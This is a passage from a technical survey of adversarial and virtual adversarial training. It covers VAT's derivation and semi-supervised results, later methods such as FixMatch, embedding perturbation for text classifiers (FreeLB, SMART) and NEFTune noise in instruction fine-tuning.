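| PreActResNet-18 | PGD training with weight averaging | 83.5% | 49.9% |
| PreActResNet-18 | RPAT | 82.3% | 50.8% |
| PreActResNet-18 | RAAT# | 82.8% | 51.7% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | PGD training | 87.5% | 51.0% |
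| WideResNet-28-10 | RAAT | 87.5% | 51.8% |

RAAT improves on plain PGD training in both columns, by about one point at most. Weight averaging, a technique from 2018, still has higher clean accuracy than either RPAT or RAAT#. Using a larger network raises clean accuracy by about four points, more than any of the new methods. Some figures for competing methods come from their original papers rather than new runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

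RAAT gained more clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, but less accuracy under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, it raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 56.6% to 58.5% and its AutoAttack accuracy from 25.0% to 25.7%. Cons-AT, an older method that also penalises inconsistent predictions, matched RAAT's clean accuracy and was 0.3 points worse under attack. On CIFAR-10, even the WideResNet trained with RAAT is still almost eight points below the 95.2% that ordinary training reached in the 2019 comparison, so these methods have recovered very little of the lost accuracy.

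## Virtual adversarial training, which needs no labels

Virtual adversarial training (VAT) looks for the perturbation that changes the network's prediction most, instead of the one that raises the loss most. This search needs no label, so the network can also learn from unlabelled examples. Its penalty closely resembles the second term of TRADES, which came four years later, but VAT was designed mainly to lower the error on ordinary test data.

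### A prediction in place of the label

*Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method, and *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) extended it to convolutional networks. In adversarial training, the label is a list of target probabilities, 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. This list is unknown for an unlabelled image, so virtual adversarial training uses the probabilities the network currently predicts instead. "Virtual" refers to this substitute label.

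If θ̂ stands for the current weights, the penalty at an input x is

$$R(x,\theta)=\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\hat\theta}(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x+r)\big),\qquad r=\arg\max_{\|r'\|_2\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\hat\theta}(x)\,\|\,p_{\hat\theta}(x+r')\big)$$

In the second expression, r is the perturbation of length at most ε that changes the prediction most. The first expression measures that change. Training treats the prediction at x as a fixed target, so each step pulls the prediction at x + r towards it. In 2015, Miyato and colleagues found that fixing the target improved performance on new data.

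With Nₗ labelled and Nᵤ unlabelled examples, the full objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{N_l}\sum_{\text{labelled}}L(\theta,x,y)\;+\;\frac{\alpha}{N_l+N_u}\sum_{\text{all inputs}}R(x,\theta)$$

The first sum is the ordinary loss on clean labelled examples. The second covers every input, labelled or not, and α sets its weight.

Many virtual labels are wrong early in training, but the penalty can still help because it only requires nearby inputs to receive similar predictions. Miyato and colleagues illustrated this with eight labelled and 1,000 unlabelled points in a plane. At first the network's decision boundary ran through clusters of points, and the penalty was high for points near it. As training reduced the penalty, the boundary moved out of the clusters, and the labelled points influenced the predictions for their unlabelled neighbours.

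### Finding the worst direction

FGSM cannot find r because, as in TRADES, the gradient of the divergence is zero at the clean input. The first term that matters is the second-order one:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\hat\theta}(x)\,\|\,p_{\hat\theta}(x+r)\big)\approx\tfrac12\,r^\top H r$$

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the divergence with respect to r. An eigenvector of H is a direction that H stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretching factor. The expression is largest when r has the full length ε and points along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, λ₁. The penalty is then about ½ε²λ₁.

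For a 784-pixel image of a digit, H has more than 600,000 entries, and the time to find its eigenvectors grows with the cube of the number of pixels. VAT avoids this with two shortcuts.

Power iteration finds the top eigenvector of H by starting with a random vector d of length one, multiplying it by H, rescaling the result to length one, and repeating. Each multiplication scales the part of d along each eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue, so the part along the top eigenvector soon dominates. For example, if H has two eigenvalues, 10 and 1, and d starts at (0.6, 0.8) along their eigenvectors, one multiplication gives (6, 0.8), which rescales to (0.99, 0.13).

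The other shortcut is a finite difference, which gives the product Hd without computing H. The product is the rate at which the gradient of the divergence changes along d. Since the gradient is zero at r = 0, its value at a nearby point ξd is enough:

$$Hd\approx\frac{1}{\xi}\,\nabla_r\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\hat\theta}(x)\,\|\,p_{\hat\theta}(x+r)\big)\Big|_{r=\xi d}$$

Miyato and colleagues set ξ to 10⁻⁶. The factor 1/ξ disappears when the algorithm rescales the vector.

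In practice, a single iteration was enough. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, the test error was 14.18% with one iteration, 14.19% with two and 14.25% with four. Miyato and his co-authors concluded that the largest eigenvalue was far above the second in their networks, but warned that this might not hold for other models or data. The number of classes also limits the search. With ten classes, H has at most nine nonzero eigenvalues, however many pixels the image has. With two classes it has at most one, and a single iteration finds the corresponding direction exactly.

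### The training step

With one power iteration, a training step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of inputs, compute the network's predictions for them, and keep these as fixed targets.
2. For each input, draw a random vector d of length one.
3. Compute the divergence between the predictions at x and at x + ξd, and use backpropagation to get its gradient g with respect to the perturbation.
4. Set r = εg/‖g‖₂.
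5. Compute the divergence between the target and the prediction at x + r, and find its gradient with respect to the weights, with r held fixed.
6. Multiply this gradient by α, add the gradient of the ordinary loss on a batch of labelled examples, and update the weights.

The algorithm printed in the 2017 paper omits ε in step 4, which would give every perturbation a length of one. The derivation in the same paper and the 2015 algorithm both include ε.

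With K power iterations, each step runs backpropagation K + 2 times: K times to find r, once for the penalty and once for the labelled loss. With K = 1, this is three times as many runs as ordinary training on a batch of the same size. Semi-supervised training takes more computation, because the penalty is usually computed on a larger batch than the labelled loss. For SVHN and CIFAR-10, Miyato and colleagues used 32 labelled images and 128 images for the penalty, so each step ran backpropagation on 32 + 2 × 128 = 288 images, nine times as many as training on the labelled images alone.

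Step 5 treats the worst perturbation, r, as fixed, although it changes when the weights change. Goodfellow's experiments with smoother attacks had not settled whether a training step should take this into account. Miyato and colleagues tried it in 2015 and found that the derivative of r with respect to the weights was so unstable that the penalty no longer regularised effectively. Leaving out this derivative gave better results on new data.

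### A worked example

Logistic regression shows which inputs the penalty affects most. The model gives one class the probability p = σ(w·x), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and the other class the rest. A perturbation r shifts the score by w·r, and to second order the divergence is ½p(1 − p)(w·r)². The worst r points along w, which gives

$$R\approx\tfrac12\,\varepsilon^2\,p(1-p)\,\|w\|_2^2$$

With ‖w‖ = 5 and ε = 0.1, the perturbation shifts the score by 0.5. The table compares the approximation with the exact divergence for shifts towards and away from the decision boundary.

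| Probability p | Distance from the boundary | Approximate penalty | Exact, towards the boundary | Exact, away from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.020 | 0.022 | 0.018 |
| 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The second-order formula gives the same value for both directions, so the random starting vector determines which one the algorithm uses. At this budget the choice makes little difference.

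An input on the boundary has about five times the penalty of an input classified with 95% probability. Training can lower the total penalty in two ways. One is to shrink w, but this makes every prediction less certain, which raises the ordinary loss on labelled examples the model classifies correctly. The other is to move the boundary to where there are few inputs. Unlabelled examples help with this because they show where the inputs are.

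The penalty does little to correct confident mistakes. If the model gives the correct class a probability of only 0.05, the VAT penalty is about 0.006, the same as at 0.95, because p(1 − p) is equal for the two. Adversarial training with the label would raise the loss on this example from 3.00 to 3.48, an increase about 80 times the VAT penalty. VAT therefore relies on the labelled examples to put the right class on each side of the boundary.

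In linear regression with Gaussian noise of variance s², the penalty is ε²‖w‖²/(2s²) at every input, so it is the same as weight decay and unlabelled inputs add nothing. The two methods differ when the model is parameterised another way. For example, if each effective weight is the cube of a stored number, weight decay penalises the stored numbers, while VAT still penalises the effective weights because it depends only on the model's predictions. Miyato and colleagues considered this an important advantage for deep networks, where a weight's effect on the output depends on all the other layers.

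The formula ½ε²λ₁ also implies that, for small perturbations, the strength of the penalty depends only on the product αε², so only one of the two settings needs tuning. Miyato and his co-authors fixed α at 1 in their benchmark experiments and adjusted only ε.

### Classes separated by sparse regions

Moving the boundary away from the data helps only if the true boundary between the classes also runs through a region with few inputs. Many semi-supervised methods make this assumption. The survey *Small Data Challenges in Big Data Era* (Qi and Luo, 2019) describes it as the idea that a robust model should avoid placing its decision boundary where the data are dense. The assumption is plausible for photographs of cats and trucks, since few images lie halfway between the two.

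Virtual adversarial training fails when a class boundary cuts through the middle of the data. Suppose the input is a person's height, drawn from a single bell-shaped distribution, and the two classes are people above and below the average. The correct boundary is where the data are densest. For a logistic model with a weight of 5 on height, measured in standard deviations, the average penalty is about six times as large when the boundary is at the average as when it is two standard deviations away. The unlabelled heights therefore push the boundary away from the average, and only the labelled ones keep it there.

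Even when the assumption holds, ε has to suit the shape of the data, because a round neighbourhood cannot follow a curved cluster. *Adversarial Transformations for Semi-Supervised Learning* (Suzuki and Sato, 2020) tested VAT on "two moons", a standard toy problem with two interlocking crescents of points. Each crescent had 10 labelled and 30 unlabelled points. With a small ε, the neighbourhoods of separate points in the same crescent did not overlap, and the boundary cut across a crescent. With a large ε, the neighbourhoods reached into the other crescent, so the penalty favoured the same prediction for points of different classes. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Oliver, Odena and colleagues, 2018) found that VAT did draw the correct boundary on another version of the problem, so the failure depends on the spacing of the points and the choice of ε.

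### Results with all the labels

Random perturbation training is the control that isolates the effect of choosing the worst direction. It uses the same penalty as VAT but skips the power iteration, so the perturbation has length ε and a random direction. A random perturbation has much less effect than the worst one of the same length, so a fair comparison must allow larger random perturbations. On MNIST, Miyato and colleagues searched values of ε up to 50 for random perturbations and up to 5 for VAT.

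They first tested both methods as ordinary regularisers, with every training image labelled. The MNIST network had four fully connected layers, and the CIFAR-10 network was convolutional. The table gives average test errors over ten runs on MNIST and three on CIFAR-10.

| Training method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.11% | 6.67% |
| Random perturbations | 0.84% | 6.30% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ | 0.79% | not reported |
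| Adversarial training, ℓ2 | 0.71% | not reported |
| VAT | 0.64% | 5.81% |

Random perturbations alone achieved a little over half of VAT's improvement on MNIST and somewhat less than half on CIFAR-10. VAT misclassified slightly fewer MNIST digits than adversarial training with the true labels, seven fewer in 10,000 for the ℓ2 version. A ladder network, which also learns to reconstruct its own hidden values from noisy copies, had a still lower error on MNIST, 0.57%.

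On CIFAR-10, VAT lowered the clean error, whereas Mądry-style adversarial training raised it. One likely reason is that Miyato and his co-authors chose ε to minimise the error on clean validation images, while Mądry's group chose a budget that an attacker might use. VAT also keeps the full loss on clean labelled images and adds the penalty to it.

In the semi-supervised experiments on CIFAR-10, the perturbation size ε with the lowest validation error produced images that Miyato and his co-authors described as on the verge of total corruption. Larger values clearly over-regularised the network. The best perturbation size for lowering clean error may therefore be much larger than one chosen to be invisible.

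They also tested whether VAT made a CIFAR-10 network more robust. With perturbations of ℓ2 length around 1, the VAT network misclassified far fewer altered images than a network trained without VAT. Both sets of altered images came from VAT's own method of finding perturbations, so this is weak evidence of robustness to stronger attacks.

### Results with few labels

Choosing the worst direction matters most when labels are scarce. In the next experiments, Miyato and colleagues kept labels for only a small part of each training set and used the remaining images unlabelled.

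| Dataset | Labels | Random perturbations | VAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 6.81% | 1.36% |
| MNIST | 1,000 | 1.58% | 1.27% |
| SVHN, small convolutional network | 1,000 | 8.41% | 6.83% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 4,000 | 18.56% | 14.87% |

With 100 labels on MNIST, VAT made a fifth as many errors as the control. With 1,000 labels, the difference almost vanished. In earlier experiments, from 2015, a plain network trained on only 100 labelled digits had an error of 21.98%. VAT, which also used the unlabelled digits, reduced the error to 2.33% with the same type of network.

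Most of VAT's advantage over random perturbations seems to come from the direction it chooses, rather than from less noisy training steps. Miyato and his co-authors measured the noise in the gradient of the penalty on MNIST and found that it was up to three times as large with random perturbations as with VAT. They then trained a control that averaged the gradients from nine random perturbations at each step, which cuts the noise from the random directions to a third, and chose the best α for it. VAT still had the lower error.

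For SVHN and CIFAR-10, Miyato and his co-authors also added an entropy term, a penalty on uncertain predictions that earlier researchers had introduced:

$$-\sum_{k}p_k\log p_k$$

where pₖ is the predicted probability of class k. For two classes, the term is 0.69 when the probabilities are equal and 0.20 when they are 0.95 and 0.05. It complements VAT, because a network can make the VAT penalty zero by predicting equal probabilities everywhere, and the entropy term penalises exactly that. The entropy term can also go wrong when used alone. Oliver and colleagues trained a network with it on the two-moons problem, and the network became extremely confident at every point while its boundary still cut through the unlabelled clusters. It had bent the boundary around individual points, which VAT would penalise.

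The next table gives test errors for a larger convolutional network. The augmented versions used small random shifts of the training images and, for CIFAR-10, mirror images.

| Method | SVHN, 1,000 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| VAT | 5.77% | 14.18% |
| VAT with entropy term | 4.28% | 13.15% |
| VAT, augmented images | 5.42% | 11.36% |
| VAT with entropy term, augmented images | 3.86% | 10.55% |

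The best error rates on both datasets were lower than any earlier result in the paper's comparison. Much of this improvement came from the entropy term. On augmented CIFAR-10 images, VAT alone did about as well as the best earlier method, which had an error of 11.29% and used stronger augmentation.

### The 2018 re-evaluation

These comparisons mixed results from groups that had used different networks, training schedules and amounts of tuning. Oliver and colleagues tested the main semi-supervised methods under equal conditions. They used the same network design, a 28-layer Wide ResNet, and gave every method 1,000 trials to find good settings, as they did for the baseline that used only the labelled images.

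Among the other methods in the comparison, pseudo-labelling has the network label the unlabelled images it is confident about, then train on those labels as if they were correct. The Π-model penalises differences between two predictions for the same image under random changes. Mean Teacher compares the network's prediction with that of a copy whose weights are a running average of the network's weights during training.

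| Method | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | SVHN, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 20.26% | 12.83% |
| Pseudo-labelling | 17.78% | 7.62% |
| Π-model | 16.37% | 7.19% |
| Mean Teacher | 15.87% | 5.65% |
| VAT | 13.86% | 5.63% |
| VAT with entropy term | 13.13% | 5.35% |

VAT had the lowest error on both datasets, although on SVHN its lead over Mean Teacher was negligible without the entropy term. The re-evaluation confirmed VAT's ranking but also showed that earlier papers had overstated how much unlabelled data help. One paper had reported that the Π-model lowered the CIFAR-10 error from 34.85% to 12.36%. With a well-tuned baseline, the error fell only from 20.26% to 16.37%.

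Two methods that used no unlabelled images did about as well as VAT. A larger network with strong regularisation had an error of 13.4% after training on the 4,000 labelled images alone. Transfer learning did better, with an error of 12.09%, when Oliver and his co-authors trained the standard network on a shrunken version of ImageNet and then fine-tuned it on the 4,000 CIFAR-10 images. ImageNet contains many of the same kinds of object as CIFAR-10, but the error was still only 12.91% when they left out the 252 most similar classes. Transfer from ImageNet to the house numbers of SVHN did not work well, so this alternative needs a related labelled dataset.

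The unlabelled data in benchmarks is also unrealistically clean. Researchers create it by deleting labels from a labelled dataset, so every unlabelled image belongs to one of the known classes. Oliver and his co-authors trained networks to recognise six kinds of animal in CIFAR-10 and replaced some of the unlabelled images with images from other classes, such as vehicles. When they replaced enough images, the semi-supervised methods did worse than a network that used no unlabelled data. Oliver and his co-authors did not retune the methods for this experiment, which might have reduced the harm. The result fits the reasoning behind VAT, since the sparse regions among images of trucks reveal little about the boundary between cats and dogs.

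Choosing ε is also a problem when labels are scarce. Researchers had usually tuned settings on validation sets with more labels than the training set. The standard validation set for SVHN has about 7,000 labelled images, compared with 1,000 for training. Miyato and his co-authors had used 1,000 labelled validation digits to tune their 100-label MNIST networks. In a real application, most of those labels would go into training. By a standard statistical bound, measuring an error rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes nearly 20,000 examples. When Oliver and his co-authors reduced the validation set to a tenth the size of the labelled training set, they could no longer tell which method was best. VAT has few settings to tune, but the best ε was 6 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for SVHN, so a user cannot simply copy it from one task to another.

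### From added noise to strong augmentation

Suzuki and Sato addressed the problem of round neighbourhoods by letting the attack transform the image as well as add noise to it. Their method, RAT, uses the same power iteration as VAT to search for the worst combination of noise and a geometric change, such as a rotation, stretch or shift. Geometric changes usually leave the class intact even when they alter many pixels. The table shows Suzuki and Sato's results, which use the network and datasets of the 2018 comparison and include the entropy term for both VAT and RAT.

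| Method | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | SVHN, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| VAT | 13.68% | 5.32% |
| Random transformations | 12.71% | 6.06% |
| RAT | 11.70% | 3.10% |
| RAT, ε raised gradually during training | 11.26% | 2.86% |

Suzuki and Sato obtained almost the same VAT results as Oliver's team, which makes both sets of figures more credible. On CIFAR-10, random transformations beat VAT's worst-case noise, so the kind of change mattered more than the search for the worst one. Searching for the worst transformation helped further on both datasets. The transformations also had to suit the images. Letting every pixel move separately raised the CIFAR-10 error to 14.27%, probably because it can destroy an object's structure.

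The method that became the standard dropped the adversarial search. Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, combined consistent predictions with pseudo-labels. For each unlabelled image, FixMatch does the following:

1. Alter the image weakly, with a small shift and perhaps a mirror flip, and compute the network's prediction.
2. If the most probable class has a probability of at least 0.95, use it as the pseudo-label. Otherwise skip the image in this step.
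3. Distort the image strongly, with random changes of colour and shape and a blanked-out square.
4. Train the network to predict the pseudo-label for the distorted image.

VAT and FixMatch both train the network to give the same answer for an image and an altered copy. VAT's penalty is largest on images the network is unsure about, while FixMatch leaves those images out of its loss until the network becomes confident about them.

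On CIFAR-10, FixMatch had an error of 4.26% with 4,000 labels and 5.07% with only 250, which was still lower than VAT's error with 4,000. These figures overstate the difference, because Sohn and colleagues did not include VAT in their results table and their training setup was better for the older methods too. Mean Teacher allows a rough comparison because both studies tested it with 4,000 labels. Its error was 15.87% in the 2018 study and 9.19% in the FixMatch study. VAT with the entropy term made 17% fewer errors than Mean Teacher in the first study, and FixMatch made 54% fewer in the second. FixMatch would therefore probably have a much lower error than VAT even under equal conditions.

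According to *DoubleMatch* (2022), which extends FixMatch, methods that combine consistent predictions with pseudo-labels had come to dominate semi-supervised research, and strong augmentation designed for images was crucial to their success. VAT still has an advantage in fields where nobody knows which distortions preserve the class, because it needs only a gradient. Sohn and his co-authors, who developed FixMatch, suggested that adversarial perturbations might replace its strong augmentation. Researchers have also applied VAT to text, where there is no obvious equivalent of rotating a picture.

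### Semi-supervised learning in 2025 and 2026

FixMatch remains a common reference point. *FATE* (2025), a method for datasets with extremely few labels, calls it one of the most representative semi-supervised methods. Much of the later work changes its fixed confidence threshold. FlexMatch uses a separate threshold for each class, and SoftMatch gives uncertain images a smaller weight instead of discarding them. *MTSSL* (2026), short for "Meta-Thresholding Semi-Supervised Learning", continues the work on thresholds. VAT now appears mainly as background in such papers. For example, *Multimodal Deep Generative Model for Semi-Supervised Learning under Class Imbalance* (2026) lists it among the basic methods that FixMatch and similar approaches improved on by combining several strategies.

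Some systems still use VAT as a component. *Advancing Real-World Parking Slot Detection with Large-Scale Dataset and Semi-Supervised Baseline* (2025) uses a teacher network and a student network, and applies VAT to the features computed from an image instead of the pixels. An earlier method always used the teacher to find the perturbation, but early in training the student often gives a better direction. The newer version, Adaptive-VAT, therefore computes a perturbation from each network and keeps the one that changes the predictions more.

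Large pretrained models have changed the problem more than any of these refinements. Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025) studied CLIP and DINOv2, two vision models pretrained on very large collections of images, in *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*. A linear classifier trained on DINOv2's unchanged features, with few labelled images, was 91.7% accurate on CIFAR-10, so that dataset is no longer a demanding test of semi-supervised learning for anyone who can use such a model.

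Zhang and his co-authors assembled a harder benchmark from six datasets, including medical scans, satellite images and driving scenes. To avoid the problem of large validation sets, they chose each method's settings without using any labels. They compared four semi-supervised methods, FixMatch, FlexMatch, SoftMatch and the newer FineSSL, with fine-tuning on the labelled images alone. When training could change all the weights, labels-only fine-tuning matched or beat the semi-supervised methods, which had access to many more images. Changing only a small number of weights improved both approaches, and they remained about equal.

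Zhang and colleagues noted the similarity to the 2018 re-evaluation, in which transfer learning had beaten every semi-supervised method on CIFAR-10. They did not test VAT, so its value for pretrained vision models is unknown. They still found a use for unlabelled images. They fine-tuned several pretrained models on the labelled images, combined the models' predictions into pseudo-labels, and trained a final model on the result. This beat the existing semi-supervised methods on most of the datasets. Research on adapting pretrained models with imperfect pseudo-labels has continued, for example in *Triple Expert Learning from Noisy Labels for Semi-Supervised Vision Foundation Model Adaptation* (2026).

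## Perturbing word embeddings in text models

Changing every pixel of a photograph slightly still leaves a valid photograph, but words don't vary continuously, so no word lies one per cent of the way from "good" to "great". To apply adversarial training to text, researchers therefore perturb embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model.

### From words to vectors

A text classifier receives each word as a one-hot vector, with a 1 at that word's place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. Adding 0.01 to every entry gives a vector that no text can produce. The network's first layer replaces the one-hot vector with the word's embedding, usually a few hundred numbers that training adjusts like any other weights. These numbers can change by small amounts, and backpropagation gives the gradient of the loss with respect to them. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) therefore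 perturbed the embeddings in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*.

Since embeddings are themselves trainable, the perturbation can lose its effect during training. If every embedding becomes ten times as large and the next layer's weights shrink to a tenth, the predictions stay the same, but a perturbation of length ε has only a tenth of its former effect. Goodfellow had met the same problem in the hidden layers of maxout networks. Miyato and colleagues prevented it by normalising the embedding vₖ of each word k:

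$$\bar v_k=\frac{v_k-\mathrm{E}(v)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(v)}},\qquad \mathrm{E}(v)=\sum_j f_j v_j,\qquad \mathrm{Var}(v)=\sum_j f_j\,(v_j-\mathrm{E}(v))^2$$

Here fⱼ is the frequency of word j in the training text, and the calculation applies to each entry of the vectors separately. Multiplying all the embeddings by ten now changes nothing, because the factor cancels. Normalisation is not a regulariser by itself. On film reviews, when no perturbation was used, the error was 7.39% with normalised embeddings and 7.33% with unnormalised ones.

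### One training step

The classifier was an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a document one word at a time and updates an internal state as it goes. With a labelled document, a training step runs as follows:

1. Look up the normalised embeddings of all the words, apply dropout to them, and join them into one long vector s.
2. Compute g, the gradient of the log-probability of the correct class with respect to s.
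3. Set r = −εg/‖g‖₂, which lowers that probability as fast as possible.
4. Run the network on s + r, add the resulting loss to the ordinary loss on s, and update the weights with r held fixed.

The budget ε covers the whole document, so the words that affect the prediction most are perturbed most. In a two-word document, if the gradients for the two embeddings have lengths 3 and 4, the embeddings move by 0.6ε and 0.8ε.

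The virtual version applies the VAT penalty to s instead, with a single power iteration to find r, and includes the unlabelled documents.

### Film reviews and other documents

Miyato and colleagues first trained the LSTM to predict the next word on both the labelled and the unlabelled documents. The baseline therefore already benefits from the unlabelled text, and the experiments measure what the perturbations add. The last four columns of the table give test errors.

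| Dataset | Labelled | Unlabelled | Baseline | Adversarial | Virtual | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25,000 | 50,000 | 7.39% | 6.21% | 5.91% | 6.09% |
| Elec (reviews of electronics) | 24,792 | 197,025 | 6.24% | 5.61% | 5.54% | 5.40% |
| RCV1 (news, 55 topics) | 15,564 | 668,640 | 7.40% | 7.12% | 7.05% | 6.97% |
| Rotten Tomatoes (short film-review snippets) | 9,596 | 7,911,684 | 17.9% | 16.8% | 19.1% | 16.6% |
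| DBpedia (Wikipedia, 14 categories) | 560,000 | none | 0.90% | 0.79% | 0.76% | not reported |

On IMDB, virtual adversarial training cut the baseline's errors by a fifth, or 370 fewer mistakes on 25,000 test reviews. This matched the best earlier result, an error rate of 5.94%, which came from a more complex network. Ordinary adversarial training, which used only the labelled reviews, eventually overfitted even on the task of resisting perturbations, while the virtual version's test loss stayed low until the end of training.

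Replacing the chosen direction with Gaussian noise lost most of the benefit. On IMDB, noise on labelled reviews gave an error of 7.20%, achieving 16% of the improvement from the corresponding adversarial method. Noise on all reviews gave an error of 6.78%, achieving 41% of the improvement from its corresponding method. On DBpedia, noise lowered the error to 0.85%.

The failure on Rotten Tomatoes shows how unlabelled data can do harm. Miyato and colleagues suspected that the penalty on unlabelled text had overwhelmed the loss on the few, very short labelled snippets, making the network's predictions more stable but less accurate. Each training step used 512 documents for the penalty and 64 for the labelled loss. The unlabelled text also came from a different source, Amazon film reviews, and a mismatch of this kind hurt semi-supervised image classifiers in the 2018 re-evaluation. Adding the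 labelled adversarial loss reduced the error to 16.6%, the lowest of the four.

The perturbations also made the embeddings better suited to classifying reviews. Next-word prediction gives "good" and "bad" similar embeddings, because both fit before the same nouns. In the baseline, "bad" was the third-nearest word to "good". After adversarial training it was the 19th, and after virtual adversarial training the 21st. The training pushes such words apart so that a small change to an embedding doesn't reverse a review's predicted sentiment.

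### Fine-tuning pretrained models

By 2019 most text classifiers started from a transformer such as BERT or its successor RoBERTa, already trained on a very large text collection. Fine-tuning then adjusts all the weights for a specific task, often with only a few thousand examples, so overfitting is a serious risk. GLUE, the standard benchmark at the time, combines nine English tasks. In one of them, RTE, the model must decide whether one passage implies another, with only 2,500 training examples to learn from.

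Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, perturbed the embeddings of tokens (words or pieces of words) and left the vectors that encode their positions alone. They did not normalise the embeddings. That is probably less risky in fine-tuning, which is short and starts from embeddings that are already trained. Their method works as follows:

1. Start from a small random perturbation δ.
2. Run backpropagation on the perturbed embeddings, which gives one gradient for the weights and another for δ. Save the weight gradient.
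3. Move δ a fixed distance along its own gradient, and bring it back within the budget if necessary.
4. Do steps 2 and 3 two or three times, then update the weights once with the average of the saved gradients.

PGD training computes the same intermediate gradients but uses only the last perturbation to update the weights. FreeLB trains on every point along the path with no more computation than PGD, though it still takes two or three times as much as ordinary fine-tuning. Dropout complicates this by switching off different units at each step, so each update to δ is computed on a slightly different network. Keeping the same units off throughout raised the median score on RTE from 87.1 to 88.1.

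Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, used a penalty that needs no label, close to those of VAT and TRADES. If x is the embedded text, the objective for one example is

$$L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x+\delta)\,\|\,p_\theta(x)\big)\Big]+\mu D$$

The middle term measures the divergence in both directions. The last term, D, applies the same measure to the predictions of the current network and those of a copy that uses a running average of its earlier weights. This keeps each update from changing the predictions much, which helps preserve what the model learned in pretraining.

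The table compares the methods on the larger version of RoBERTa, using the GLUE development sets. The scores are accuracies in per cent, except on CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical), where the score is a correlation multiplied by 100.

| Task | Training examples | Ordinary fine-tuning | PGD | FreeLB | SMART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 2,500 | 86.6 | 87.4 | 88.1 | 92.0 |
| CoLA | 8,500 | 68.0 | 69.7 | 71.1 | 70.6 |
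| SST-2 (sentiment) | 67,000 | 96.4 | 96.4 | 96.8 | 96.9 |
| MNLI (implication) | 393,000 | 90.2 | 90.5 | 90.6 | 91.1 |

The gains are large on the two small datasets and under one point on the others. Jiang and colleagues also varied the amount of training data on SNLI, another implication task. SMART raised the accuracy of a strong model by 0.8 points with 1% of the examples and by 0.1 points with all 549,367. This supports the idea that adversarial training helps most when data are scarce, although a less accurate model also has more room to improve.

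Gains on hidden test sets were smaller. FreeLB raised BERT's overall GLUE score from 78.3 to 79.4, and a RoBERTa ensemble's from 88.5 to 88.8. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, FreeLB beat Zhu and colleagues' own baseline by 1.25 points on the development set, but it scored 72.2% on the test set, against 72.1% for the published RoBERTa.

It is also unclear how much the smoothing itself contributes. SMART raised BERT's accuracy on RTE from 63.5% to 71.2%. Without the adversarial penalty, accuracy was still 70.8%, a difference of about one example on RTE's small development set. Without the other penalty, D, it remained 71.2%, so either penalty alone gave all or nearly all of the gain on this task. The adversarial penalty mattered more on MNLI, where removing it cut the gain from 1.1 points to 0.3.

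Zhu and colleagues measured smoothness by searching around each correctly classified example for the largest increase in loss. FreeLB networks had the smallest increases on all three tasks tested, and the researchers linked this to better generalisation. But a smaller increase did not always come with a higher score. On MRPC, which asks whether two sentences are paraphrases, the FreeLB network's typical loss increase was almost two thirds smaller than the ordinary network's, yet in this comparison it scored 91.2 and the ordinary one 91.7. On CoLA, the PGD network had a loss increase about 20 times that of the ordinary network and still scored higher.

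### Noise in the fine-tuning of chat models

The best-known later method, *NEFTune* (Jain, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), fine-tunes language models to follow instructions and adds random noise to the embeddings instead of searching for the worst direction. It draws each entry of the noise uniformly between −1 and 1 and multiplies it by α/√(Ld), where L is the number of tokens and d is the length of each embedding. The whole perturbation has a length of about α/√3, however long the text is.

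AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older model. On this test, noise raised the share of preferred answers from 29.8% to 64.7% for LLaMA-2-7B fine-tuned on the Alpaca dataset. The gains on three other datasets were between 7 and 10 points. Scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning did not measurably change.

Less overfitting explains part of the gain. The model trained with noise had a higher loss on its training examples and a slightly lower loss on a different instruction dataset, and it reproduced less of the exact wording of its training answers. Its answers were also longer, and longer answers tend to score better on AlpacaEval, but Jain and colleagues argued that length alone could not account for the gain. *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024) gives some indirect support for this, since in one of its fine-tuning runs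 the answers became shorter after an early phase while the win rate kept rising. The gains were much smaller when Jain and colleagues used QLoRA, which uses less memory because it trains small added matrices on top of a compressed model. For a model with 30 billion parameters, they ranged from 0.1 to 2 points, depending on α.

NEFTune is now routinely used in fine-tuning and has become a standard baseline. *Instruction Finetuning DeepSeek-R1-8B Model Using LoRA and NEFTune* (2026) applies it to a corpus of just 1,693 financial sentences. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) and *Ambient LLMs* (2026) both compare newer methods with it. *Ambient LLMs* also compares against label smoothing and a penalty on moving the weights away from their pretrained values.

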